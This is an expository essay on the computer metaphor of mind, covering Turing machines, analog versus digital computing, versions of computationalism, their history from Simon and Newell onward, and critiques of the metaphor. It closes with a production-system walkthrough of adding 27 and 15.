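# The computer metaphor of mind and brain, from if-then programs to information processing

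## What it means to call the mind or the brain a computer

Since the 1940s many scientists and philosophers have described the mind, or the brain, as a computer. Some mean literally that thinking is computing, in the same sense that a laptop computes. Others find the computer a useful comparison, or borrow words from computing (the brain "stores" a memory, "encodes" a sound, "runs" an algorithm) without giving the comparison much thought. The computer metaphor is the practice of describing or explaining the mind or brain in computing terms, whether or not the speaker means them literally. Computationalism is the narrower, literal claim that cognition (perceiving, remembering, reasoning and so on) is or requires computation.

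Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes computationalism as the main paradigm in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, neuroscientists, linguists, computer scientists and philosophers. He reports that some critics find it empty and others find it fundamentally misguided. A single claim could hardly be both, but Colombo sees computationalism as a cluster of positions that share the idea that the mind is somehow computational.

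### When computers were people

According to *computer / compute* (2025), an entry on the etymology website Wordorigins, "computer" meant a person who calculates in a 1613 book. Writers were using the word for machines by the mid-nineteenth century, and for programmable electronic machines shortly after the Second World War.

For decades in between, computing was a job. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes the work of Gertrude Blanch, mathematical director of a US government project that began producing standard tables in 1938. Blanch broke complex calculations into basic steps and divided them among workers with only elementary skills, who could all work at once. The older sense of "computer" lasted well into the electronic age. When Kathleen Wicker was assigned to work on one of NASA's first electronic computers in the mid-1950s, she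 hardly knew what a computer was. "I thought it was a woman," she recalled in an interview in the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*.

The mathematician Alan Turing based his account of computing on a person doing calculations. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked whether a mechanical procedure could determine which formulas of logic are provable (*Entscheidungsproblem* means "decision problem"). To answer this, he had to define what a person can do by following rules. The "computer" in his paper is a person, referred to as "he", who writes symbols on paper divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book.

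### Algorithms and the machines that follow them

An algorithm is a finite list of elementary steps, none requiring ingenuity, that turns an input into an output. In long division, for example, you work out how many times the divisor goes into the first few digits, write that number down, multiply it by the divisor, subtract the result, bring down the next digit, and repeat until no digits remain.

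A process can be perfectly regular without being an algorithm. The neuroscientist Romain Brette gives the example of the solar system. The planets obey laws, and an astronomer can run an algorithm that predicts their positions, but the planets do not move by carrying out a finite set of elementary operations in a certain order. Brette (2022) points out in *Brains as Computers* that reproducing any physical system's behaviour with an algorithm does not show that the system itself runs one.

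A program is a set of explicit instructions that fixes in advance what a machine will do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used a household example to explain an important kind of instruction, one that is repeated until a condition is met. A mother wants her son Tommy to stop at the cobbler's each morning before school until her shoes are ready. She can ask him every day, or she can put up one notice in the hall with instructions to stop there each morning and to destroy the notice once he has the shoes. The notice works as a small program, and it shows how a few instructions can direct a long series of actions.

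In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a computable function is one that some algorithm can carry out. Different algorithms can compute the same function. To divide 17 by 5, one child might do long division while another keeps subtracting 5 until less than 5 is left, and both get 3 remainder 2. No algorithm exists for some functions. Turing proved, for instance, that no algorithm can decide for every computing machine, given its description, whether it will print digits forever.

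The machines in that proof are now known as Turing machines, and each is a stripped-down model of the person at the desk. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head scans one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The current state and the scanned symbol together settle what happens next: whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether the head moves one square left or right, and which state follows. The first example in Turing's paper prints 0 and 1 alternately without end. With its states numbered from 1 to 4, this is the whole machine:

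| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

Turing claimed that devices this simple can do everything a human calculator can do, and he based his argument on human limits. People can take in only so many symbols at a glance; nobody can tell without counting whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A person needs only finitely many symbols and states of mind, because among infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. The person's work on paper breaks down into small steps, each of which changes one symbol or shifts attention a short distance. A machine with one internal state for each of the person's states of mind can therefore take the same steps. Turing admitted that such arguments ultimately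 appeal to intuition, but later writers have almost universally accepted his conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

Turing's conclusion is about calculating with pencil and paper. It does not establish whether recognising a face or catching a ball is also a sort of calculation, done without awareness. Brette is right that anyone who says it is needs separate evidence.

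Turing next turned the table of instructions itself into a number. He gave each mark in the table a code, so that the first row above becomes 3133253117 and the entire machine becomes a number of 47 digits. A number is a string of symbols, so it can go on the tape of another machine. Turing designed a machine that scans such a description and prints whatever the described machine would have printed. This machine is universal, meaning that it can compute any computable function if it has the right instructions and enough memory. A universal machine is like a player piano, which plays whatever roll the owner loads. A laptop is also universal, except that its memory is limited. Most Turing machines are like a musical box, which plays only the tune on its cylinder. The machine in the table computes, but nobody can program it to do anything else.

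### Digital, analog and representation

Human computers also used slide rules, a kind of computing that Turing's analysis does not cover. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) distinguishes digital from analog computing by how a device represents numbers. Digital computing represents a number by its digits and works on those digits, as in long division. Analog computing represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, which on a slide rule is length. The marks on a slide rule stand at distances proportional to the logarithms of their numbers, so laying one length after another multiplies the numbers. In an electrical circuit, Maley explains, a digital device might hold the number 86 as its binary digits, 1010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog device would hold it as 86 volts in a single element.

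A more familiar explanation of the difference is that digital devices change in jumps and analog devices change smoothly. *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, a New York Times opinion piece defending the comparison, contrasts a digital watch with an old-fashioned one. This is a good introduction, but Maley argues that analog devices can move in steps too. A station clock whose minute hand jumps once a minute is still analog because it shows the time by the hand's angle.

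A nerve cell either fires or does not, which looks digital, but the rate at which it fires is a magnitude. Maley gives the example of a moth that bats hunt. The louder the bat's call, the faster certain cells in the moth's hearing system fire. At a low rate the moth steers away from the sound, and at a high rate it manoeuvres erratically, for example by folding its wings. The firing rate represents the loudness of the call, and so how close the bat is.

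A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The needle of a fuel gauge represents the level in the tank, and if it sticks at "full" as the tank empties, it misrepresents that level. The depth of a puddle also varies with the rainfall, but it doesn't represent the rainfall, because no depth would count as an error.

Philosophers disagree about whether computing requires representation. Maley holds that it does: someone who slides two sticks back and forth is not computing anything if the sticks' lengths stand for nothing. By contrast, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, one can consistently hold that cognition requires computation while denying that it works on representations. If Maley is right, showing that the brain contains no representations would also show that it does not compute.

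### Metaphor, analogy, theory and literal statement

An analogy explicitly compares two things, as in "memory is like a filing cabinet". A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another, without stating the comparison, as when a neuroscientist writes of the brain's "hardware". A theory is a general account of how something works, and evidence can count against it. A literal statement uses its words in their ordinary or technical sense, so "this contraption of marbles is a computer" is literally true if the contraption computes.

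One scientist may say "the brain runs algorithms" as a metaphor, while another may mean it literally, as part of a theory. Some computationalists use such sentences in a third way, as advice on method. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes strong computationalism, the view that the mind is a computational system, from weak computationalism, the view that scientists need computational theories to explain cognition properly, whether or not the mind is a computer. Proof that the brain is not literally a computer would refute the strong view but not the weak one.

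### Six versions of the claim

*In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022) collects eight groups' answers to the same four questions, starting with what they understand by the computer metaphor. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek replied that it "means different things to different people". Some use it for the actual algorithm behind higher thought, and others only to describe the brain as a system that processes information. Critics then aim objections to one version at people who hold another, which Cisek thinks leads to fruitless debate.

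The dispute over programmability supports his point. Critics often object that the mind is not a programmable, general-purpose machine. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, computationalists who liken the mind to a Turing machine need not claim that it is programmable, since most Turing machines are not. The objection does not count against the claim that the mind computes, only against the claim that the brain is a computer in the sense of something programmable, which is how Brette defines the word (the definition is disputed). Such misunderstandings are still common. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computationalism, has to answer the reply that it addresses a version of the view that philosophers and cognitive scientists have already substantially revised.

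Cisek orders the versions of the metaphor by starting with the most specific and removing its assumptions. He begins with the cognitive psychologists of the mid-twentieth century, who wrote their explanations of mental functions as computer programs, with if-then rules, memory buffers and explicit storage and retrieval of symbolic beliefs. They agreed that living tissue did not resemble any of this, but thought the difference irrelevant because they saw the mind through another metaphor, the virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software on a different physical computer. In this metaphor, the brain is the hardware and mental functions are the software.

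One version of the computer metaphor drops the program and keeps only mathematical operations such as Boolean logic or linear algebra. It explains the mind or brain as a network of simple units that learns from examples. A still weaker version makes no commitment to any particular inner workings and describes a device that transforms input patterns into output patterns. Cisek equates this with information processing, which many neuroscientists tacitly assume is just what brains do. He thinks that brains are for controlling behaviour and that even this version misses that.

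Cisek's list is shorter than the one below because he treats rules, software and symbols more or less as one idea, and does not separate input-output mapping from information processing. The list below separates these ideas because people accept some of them and reject others that are closely related.

- Rule-program version: mental processes are programs made of explicit if-then rules working on stored symbols.
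- Software version: the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to the machine that runs it.
- Symbol version: thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of internal symbols that have structure and meaning.
- Network version: the brain computes through many simple connected units, with no stored list of rules.
- Input-output version: the brain computes functions, that is, it maps inputs to outputs, by whatever internal means.
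- Information-processing version: the brain's main job is to take in, transform and use information.

The claims grow roughly more general down the list, but they are not strictly ordered. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam held a form of the software version. He proposed that mental states are states of an abstract machine, much like the numbered states in the table above, and that neurons or a Martian's silicon could equally well realise them. Such states have no parts, so the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John would be two states with nothing in common. A person can therefore take the mind to be the brain's software without supposing that thoughts are built from symbols.

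Similarly, at the bottom of the list, a person can grant that the brain maps inputs to outputs and still deny that processing information is its main job, as Cisek does. So the information-processing version, though vague, makes a claim about the brain's purpose that the input-output version does not.

Each version of the computer metaphor should be clear about what it claims and what would count against it. The claim may concern the mind or the brain, and it may cover all of mental life or only part of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists hold that cognition is computation but emotion is not, and some also leave out perception and movement. If a defender can't say what would count against a version, it probably doesn't claim much. On Maley's view, the brain does not compute if it has no representations, or if its mechanisms respond to something other than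 the properties that do the representing.

A biologist who searches the cortex and finds no if-then rules has not refuted a psychologist who holds both the rule-program version and the software version. The psychologist would expect that result, since nobody finds the lines of a program by looking at a chip through a microscope. The biologist would first have to refute the software version by showing that the brain does not divide into a program and a machine that runs it.

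## Where the comparison came from, and whether it is a metaphor

The psychologists who first wrote their explanations as computer programs were breaking with behaviourism, which dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. Behaviourists wanted to explain behaviour only by what could be observed, which excluded thoughts. Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, reduces the most radical form, B. F. Skinner's, to the formula b = f(s), in which behaviour (b) depends only on the pattern of sensory input (s). On this view, Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the clicks of a metronome because the clicks had often come with food, and whatever happened inside the dog was left in a "black box".

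In the 1950s and 1960s, critics of behaviourism argued that psychology had to consider what happens inside the organism. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats flavoured water and then made them feel sick, and the rats learned to avoid the flavour in a single trial. When an electric shock followed the same taste, the rats had great difficulty learning to avoid it. Under the laws of conditioning the two cases should be alike, so the difference has to come from the rat. In a 1959 review of Skinner's book on language, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that conditioning alone cannot explain how people learn to speak. Gigerenzer suspects that Chomsky's review did more to bring behaviourism down than the experiments did.

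Psychologists now needed words for what happened in the mind. In *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), lectures that he was too ill to finish or deliver, the mathematician John von Neumann likened nerve cells to vacuum tubes, the switches in early electronic computers, but warned of the differences. Turing had already dismissed one similarity in 1950, that nerves and modern computers both run on electricity. He reasoned that electricity can't be what matters, because Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical.

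Herbert Simon, who had been studying how organisations make decisions, compared the computer with the mind. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account, *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, is based partly on his letters. Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of people and computers alike as systems that manipulate symbols. With Allen Newell he wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems by trial and error, using rules of thumb such as preferring steps that brought it closer to the goal. They first tried it out with people, with Simon's wife, children and graduate students each playing the part of one subroutine.

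In 1957 Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words about machines without defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they used the words exactly as they would for people.

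The prediction had not come true when the ten years ended in 1967. That year Ulric Neisser published *Cognitive Psychology*, the textbook that gave the new field its name, and compared the psychologist's task to finding out how a computer has been programmed. In 1970 Michael Apter, an early defender of computer simulation in psychology, listed four ways computers resemble brains. Both are general-purpose devices, process information, can contain models of other things, and achieve their intellectual feats by carrying out many primitive operations.

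Miłkowski (2018), in *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling*, defends computationalism but thinks Apter's list needs repair. Human behaviour is flexible only within limits, and no physical computer is strictly universal either. Brains and computers both process information if that means only having parts that can vary and that affect one another, but then so does any causal process. The third likeness goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that a model need only work like the thing it models, as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor did, though its pulleys and levers looked nothing like the sea. Many later computationalists spoke instead of symbols, whose form has only an arbitrary connection with what they stand for, so it is unclear which ability brains and computers are supposed to share. As for the fourth likeness, a single nerve cell may do something much more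 complicated than a primitive operation.

### Tools that became theories

Universities had computers for years before most psychologists thought of the mind as a computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Mind as Computer*, explain the delay by what they call the tools-to-theories heuristic. Scientists who use a new tool every day begin to see their subject in terms of the tool, and their colleagues are more likely to accept the resulting theory if they use the tool too.

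Gigerenzer had first described this pattern for statistics, in *From Tools to Theories* (1991). When two tones are very close in pitch, people hear them as the same. Psychologists used to explain this by saying that the difference had to cross a threshold. After statistical testing became routine in their laboratories, they began to describe the listener as a statistician who tests the hypothesis that the tones differ and balances false alarms against misses. The new theory used the same mathematics as the statistical method.

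Simon, who developed the theory, said openly that computers had shaped it. Computers do one thing after another, so he found it natural to suppose that people do too, and he built EPAM, his program for simulating memorising, so that the amount learned would be roughly proportional to the time spent.

The evidence about acceptance of the computer metaphor comes largely from Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the new psychology. In an average week in 1965–66, its PDP-4C computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969, the Center had run no simulations of thinking. At Carnegie-Mellon, Simon's own university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "stuck as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared". According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the metaphor spread widely only after personal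 computers arrived in laboratories in the late 1970s.

Simon found this explanation of the delay convincing but thought the account of discovery was too one-sided, because engineers and mathematicians had used computers without seeing a resemblance to the mind. He and Newell had already been trying to describe how people process information, in studies of organisations and of an Air Force early-warning station.

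The dates fit the thesis less neatly than its proponents suggest. Simon estimated that the number of information-processing psychologists at Carnegie-Mellon had doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, and Apple did not sell its first computers until 1976. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* also dates the dominance of computationalism to the 1970s. Familiarity with computers may well have helped, but much of the growth came before most psychologists could have had one on their desks.

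If scientists can come to accept a theory because of the equipment in their laboratories, it is hard to see how they are tracking the truth. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, answer this philosophical worry by arguing that where a theory came from and whether it is justified are separate questions, but that knowing the first can help with the second, because critics can then look for assumptions that may have come from the tool. One of Gigerenzer's examples is Willem Levelt's 1989 model of speaking, whose processing components work in isolation from one another. Isolating components is good practice in programming, but critics have called it unrealistic as an account of speech.

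### Ninety years of metaphors

Dedre Gentner and Jonathan Grudin measured how psychologists' descriptions of the mind had changed. Gentner and Grudin (1985), in *The Evolution of Mental Metaphors in Psychology. A 90-Year Retrospective*, took the journal *Psychological Review* and read the first issue from 1894, then from 1905, 1915 and so on to 1975. They recorded every comparison of the mind, or part of it, with something non-mental, counting each metaphor once per article. The nine issues yielded 265 metaphors. An earlier conference version, Gentner and Grudin's *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, gives the details. There were 68 articles, 48 of which contained metaphors, and the metaphors fell into these groups:

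| Kind of metaphor | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 80 | hearing works like an adjustable electronic filter |
| Conventional | 71 | "mental health" |
| Spatial | 61 | something hides in the background of the mind |
| Animate beings | 23 | ideas struggle with one another |
| Neural | 16 | big ideas short-circuit smaller ones |
| Unclassifiable | 14 | |

Systems metaphors, which liken the mind to a set of parts interacting by laws, numbered 5 in the three issues of 1894–1915 and were the largest group by 1955–75. Metaphors likening the mind to an animate being almost disappeared. Metaphors of all kinds were scarce in the middle of the period (1925–45 in the conference version, 1935–55 in the article), which Gentner and Grudin attribute to behaviourists' reluctance to talk about the mind.

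The sample is small, and systems metaphors include mathematics and physics as well as computers, so the count doesn't measure the rise of the computer metaphor alone. The examples do suggest that systems metaphors appealed because they gave predictions an experimenter could check. In 1894 one author wrote that memory moves more easily from a name to a person than the other way, as a fish swims more easily downriver. That comparison gives no further predictions. In 1955 another author described learning by the equation θ = r/(r + i), where r is the number of relevant elements in a situation, i is the number of irrelevant ones, and θ is a constant for conditioning. With 6 relevant and 2 irrelevant elements, θ is 0.75, and adding two more irrelevant elements should lower it to 0.6.

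Computing words do not guarantee this precision. Gentner and Grudin point out that "retrieving" and "searching" describe what people do as well as what machines do, and that a theorist can hide a little person inside one box of a flow chart. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replies that dividing the work among many little agents, each ignorant and narrow-minded, is progress.

### The argument from earlier machines

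Critics of the computer metaphor often point out that it is only the latest in a series. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) contains a typical list, taken from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus: a hydraulic clock in ancient Greece, clockwork from the fourteenth century to the nineteenth, then the steam engine, then the computer. Telephone exchanges belong on it too, since one psychologist in Gentner and Grudin's sample compared the nervous system to a switchboard. Robert Epstein's popular 2016 essay against the computer metaphor also draws on this history. Spelled out, the argument runs:

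1. In each period, people have explained the mind by the most advanced machine of the time.
2. People later gave up each of the earlier explanations.
3. The computer is the most advanced machine of our time, and people compare the mind with it for the same reason.
4. So people will give up the comparison with the computer too.

The first premise oversimplifies the history. In the early journal issues that Gentner and Grudin studied, from an age of steam engines and telephones, psychologists mostly described the mind in terms of space and living creatures. *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) mentions traditions in which people are made of clay or corn, which are not machines. The telegraph is a standard item in lists of machines compared to the mind, but people could also describe the telegraph in terms of the body. In the 1850s an English newspaper called the telegraph network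 a "nervous system of the planet".

The second premise is true of the hydraulic clock and the switchboard, but not of every comparison between a body part and a machine. The heart is a pump, and nobody expects that description to be replaced. A comparison lasts if it describes something the two things really have in common.

Defenders of computationalism mostly attack the third premise. A steam engine is a particular kind of machine, whereas computation, as Turing defined it, is a mathematical notion that does not depend on what a machine is made of. Babbage designed his computer to be made of gears, and an engineer could build one from water pipes or telephone switches. On this view, "the mind computes" places the mind in an abstract class that could also include some of the older machines, rather than likening it to the latest technology.

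This reply works better for some versions of the claim than for others. A theory in which the mind has a central processor and a separate memory store relies on features of one particular computer design, and that design could become outdated, as the switchboard did.

Another reply, which Miłkowski gives in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, is that scientists can test and reject a computational model, but nobody can really test and reject a metaphor. His example is the history of research on memory. J. Z. Young's computational ideas about memory in the 1960s, which grew out of his work on octopuses and their relatives, were largely speculative. A large-scale brain model that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012 was detailed enough to offer new predictions.

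But this doesn't fully answer the argument. If people gave up the switchboard because it turned out to be wrong, then that comparison was testable too. And scientists test individual models. Miłkowski himself says that computationalism as a whole is so abstract that it predicts almost no non-trivial facts about brains, and he calls it a research tradition rather than a theory. When a model fails, scientists can replace it with another and continue the tradition.

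So the list of old machines is poor evidence that the computer comparison will be abandoned. It is a better objection to people who think the mind must be a computer because they cannot imagine what else it could be, since someone who knew only clockwork could have concluded in the same way that the mind must be a clock.

### Who means it literally

Simon objected to "Birth of a Metaphor", the subtitle of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's 1996 paper. He told them he did not consider "mind as computer" a metaphor. He saw programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. Miłkowski counts Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) among the works that claim cognition literally involves computation.

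Pylyshyn insisted that the comparison was literal because a theorist who treats it as only a metaphor can always fall back on some unspecified similarity between mind and machine (quoted in West and Travis, 1991, *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*). But a psychologist who says, for example, that memory is literally a store with addresses has to say what the addresses are and how the mind looks them up.

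West and Travis accept this where evidence for a comparison has accumulated, but they warn that repetition can also make a metaphor seem literal. Their example is the atom as a tiny solar system, which stayed popular in American culture in the 1950s although physicists had abandoned it.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield took the comparison literally in a different way. He believed that the mind is separate from the brain and programs it, so for him, Brette explains, the brain was a computer in the full sense, with a programmer. Most neuroscientists reject this dualism, and Brette asks them who or what does the programming instead. He thinks that "evolution programs the brain" and "the brain programs itself" are both metaphors.

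The philosopher Richard Boyd held that the computer comparison is a metaphor that psychology needs. He distinguished metaphors that only help with teaching, which scientists could replace with other wording, from "theory-constitutive" metaphors, which supply the concepts used to state a theory and cannot be fully translated into literal language. Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, quotes Boyd's view that computer metaphors have provided much of the basic vocabulary of contemporary psychology. On this view, calling something a metaphor is no criticism of it. Pylyshyn's challenge still applies, though. If psychologists cannot say in other words what they mean by "encoding", it is hard to tell which findings would show that the brain doesn't do it.

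Finley argues that the literal reading faces a dilemma. If a computer is anything that turns inputs into outputs by a procedure that someone could write down, then the brain is literally a computer, but so, arguably, is a thermometer, and calling the brain a computer explains almost nothing about thinking. If a computer is something like a laptop, with a central processor, working memory and a hard drive, the claim explains more but is no longer literally true. A defender could define "computer" by just the features that brains and laptops share. Finley replies that this picks features to suit the conclusion, and then attributes to the brain a concept that people built to fit it.

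That reply seems too quick, because scientists often extend a word by keeping what several things have in common and dropping the rest. "Wave" began as a word for water and now covers sound and light, and nobody thinks light is only metaphorically a wave. The broader use is justified if the shared features explain something. Maley's account of analog computing, in which a physical quantity represents a number by its size, is one candidate for a middle definition, since it excludes many objects but does not require the brain to resemble a laptop.

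In *Computationalism Under Attack*, Cordeschi and Frixione argue that much of the criticism of computationalism is aimed at a view that nobody in classic artificial intelligence or cognitive science seriously held. They call this view the "paradigm of the computer". It holds that the mind works as a digital computer does, meaning a machine that works step by step with its memory strictly separate from its processor, or is universal, or both. Critics easily refute the claim that the mind has these features, because huge numbers of nerve cells work at the same time and some parts of the mind seem to be specialised for one job. Cordeschi and Frixione reply that computationalism is compatible with the mind having neither feature.

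Cordeschi and Frixione are right that computationalism needs neither step-by-step processing nor universal computation, but wrong that nobody endorsed these features. Simon built step-by-step processing into EPAM because computers work that way. According to Miłkowski, Newell and Simon made universal computation part of their hypothesis about intelligence, and Pylyshyn argued that cognition requires it. Cordeschi and Frixione require only one of the two features for the crude version, so the leading computationalists of the time came close enough to it to give critics a real target.

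### Borrowing in both directions

Engineers and journalists were using mental terms for computers before psychologists compared the mind to a computer. Babbage had taken his terms from the textile industry, calling the parts of his machine the "mill" and the "store", as Gigerenzer (2015) notes in *Computers*. But by the 1940s, writers about computers preferred the language of the mind. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, collect titles from that decade such as "Electrical Memory", "It Thinks With Electrons" and "Giant Brains or Machines That Think".

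Brette calls the brain-computer comparison a double metaphor. Engineers took the word "memory" from people and applied it to computers as a metaphor, and neuroscientists then used the computer's memory as a model for how brains remember. The comparison only appears to connect the physical brain to the mind, because the words for the machine came from the mind in the first place. Brette concludes that it offers no natural explanation of thinking and amounts only to the claim that all thinking, in every animal, is made of the kind of steps that educated people take when they calculate.

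Computing borrowed the word "memory" and gave it a technical meaning. It now means a set of locations, each with an address, whose contents stay the same until something changes them. A psychologist can ask whether human memory works like that, and the answer could be no. Borrowing the word back does harm when a writer slips between the two senses. Finley's comparison of the codes shows the kind of difference a shared word can hide. A computer's code converts the letter A to 01000001 and back exactly. What neuroscientists call the neural code relates a stimulus to patterns of firing only approximately, and nobody can reverse it exactly.

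Baria and Cross believe that, outside the laboratory, saying "the brain is a computer" makes people seem simpler than they are, and saying "the computer is a brain" makes machines seem wiser than they are. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had a similar concern in 1985. He thought that talking about machines as if they were people led educators to talk about people as if they were machines, and so to treat learning as building up conditioned reflexes.

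Baria and Cross give the example of Stanford Medical Center's distribution of its first COVID-19 vaccines. Administrators got access before front-line staff and blamed an "algorithm". Many people assumed that a machine-learning system had made the decision, but the algorithm was a fairly simple formula designed by a few people. Protesters in the lobby swore at the algorithm, and Baria and Cross suggest that a plainer word, such as "formula", might have directed them to the administrators instead. Baria and Cross do not deny that brains might fit an abstract definition of a computer, but they point out that a gun is literally a hole-puncher and that it would be unwise to run a public campaign saying so.

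The vaccine story is suggestive, but we don't know what the protesters would have chanted if the hospital had said "formula". Baria and Cross also rely on experiments with other metaphors, above all one by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. Two groups read the same crime statistics about a fictional city, but one group's text described crime as a beast and the other's described it as a virus. The beast group leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, and the virus group more towards reducing poverty and improving education.

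Finley uses the same experiment to argue that computing metaphors may bias researchers themselves. She focuses on embodied cognition, the theory that the systems for sensing and moving take a direct part in thinking. On this theory, part of having the concept of an apple is re-running the experience of seeing, holding and tasting apples. In the older computational theory, the body supplies information to thought but takes no part in the thinking.

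She suggests that computing metaphors bias how people think about the mind in several ways. Once a metaphor becomes familiar, people treat it as a category rather than a comparison, so they attribute the computer's properties to the brain. Related metaphors also come to mind more easily, and others, such as the mind as a garden, less easily. People influenced in this way often don't notice, and she argues that even experts can be affected. Studies of physics students have linked talk of heat as a flowing substance to mistakes on heat problems.

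Finley admits that hardly anyone has tested the effects of computing metaphors directly. Her own material contains some evidence against a strong effect. Lawrence Barsalou, one of the main proponents of embodied cognition, writes of "offline processing" and the "encoding" of memories, yet he still rejects the older computational theory. A fair test might give psychologists the same findings in computing words and in neutral words, and see whether they rate the rival theories differently. A difference would be a reason to discount some of the resistance to embodied cognition, but it would not be evidence that the theory is true.

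## The mind as a program of if-then rules

The rule-program version, in which thinking follows explicit if-then rules, makes the most detailed claim of the six. It began as a proposal about what a psychological theory should be. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that the right way to describe a person solving a problem is to write a program that goes through the same steps. They did not compare brains with computers or nerve cells with relays. They needed the computer only to work out what the theory predicted, and thought psychologists could have written such programs even if nobody had invented the computer.

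Their first example was the Logic Theorist. Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. To prove "p implies p", for instance, the program first looked for a known theorem that would yield the expression by substitution, and found none. A second method also failed. Finally, it found that it already had "p implies (p or p)", so it needed only "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

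Newell and colleagues gave the program the axioms and then, in order, the first 52 theorems of the second chapter to prove. The program stored each theorem it proved for later use. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. Then they wiped the proved theorems from its memory and gave it only Theorem 2.12, which it had earlier proved in about ten seconds. This time it failed. When they put back a single earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People, too, do better when problems come in a helpful order or with a hint.

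Simon and Newell later built the General Problem Solver, which used a strategy called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If something blocks the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Their example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start, so the parent now needs a battery.

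These programs showed that simple steps are enough to solve problems that take people some thought. They did not establish that people take the same steps, and the Logic Theorist was not designed to fit data on people. Simon and Newell's 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, which condenses their book, called the evidence on this point slender. It compared the psychologist to someone watching a conjuror. Anyone can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat, but explaining the trick means saying how the rabbit got there.

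### Adding 27 and 15 with six rules

Most computer programs stop working if someone disables one part, which makes it hard to see how a mind could acquire such a program bit by bit. Simon and Newell's answer was the production system. It has three parts:

- Rules, called productions, each with a condition ("if") and an action ("then").
- A working memory, which holds the current goal and whatever the system knows about the task at that moment.
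- A cycle. The system matches the conditions of the rules against working memory, chooses one rule that fits, and carries out its action, or "fires" it. The action changes working memory, and the cycle begins again.

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie-Mellon, wrote twelve rules for column addition. The six below are a simplified version of the set in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1981). They apply only while the goal is to add two numbers.

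- **Start:** IF there is no column in memory, THEN take the rightmost column and set the total to 0.
- **Add:** IF the column has digits left to add, THEN add the top one to the total and cross it off.
- **Carry:** IF the column has no digits left and the total is 10 or more, THEN write the total's last digit, store a carry of 1, clear the total and mark the column finished.
- **Write:** IF the column has no digits left and the total is less than 10, THEN write the total, clear it and mark the column finished.
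- **Next:** IF the column is finished and there is another to its left, THEN take that column, set the total to the carry (or to 0 if there is none) and clear the carry.
- **Finish:** IF the column is finished and there is none to its left, THEN write any carry in front and drop the goal.

Given the goal of adding 27 and 15, the system runs for nine cycles. Each row shows working memory after the rule has fired.

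| Cycle | Rule that fires | Column (digits left) | Total | Carry | Written so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | units (7, 5) | 0 | none | nothing |
| 2 | Add | units (5) | 7 | none | nothing |
| 3 | Add | units (none) | 12 | none | nothing |
| 4 | Carry | units, finished | cleared | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Next | tens (2, 1) | 1 | none | 2 |
| 6 | Add | tens (1) | 3 | none | 2 |
| 7 | Add | tens (none) | 4 | none | 2 |
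| 8 | Write | tens, finished | cleared | none | 42 |
| 9 | Finish | goal dropped | cleared | none | 42 |

No rule mentions another rule, and a programmer could list them in any order. What happens next depends only on the contents of working memory. MITECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives this as the main difference from ordinary programming. A learner could therefore pick up the rules one at a time. The rules also predict mistakes. If a child's version of Next always sets the total to 0, the child will write 32, as children who forget to carry do.

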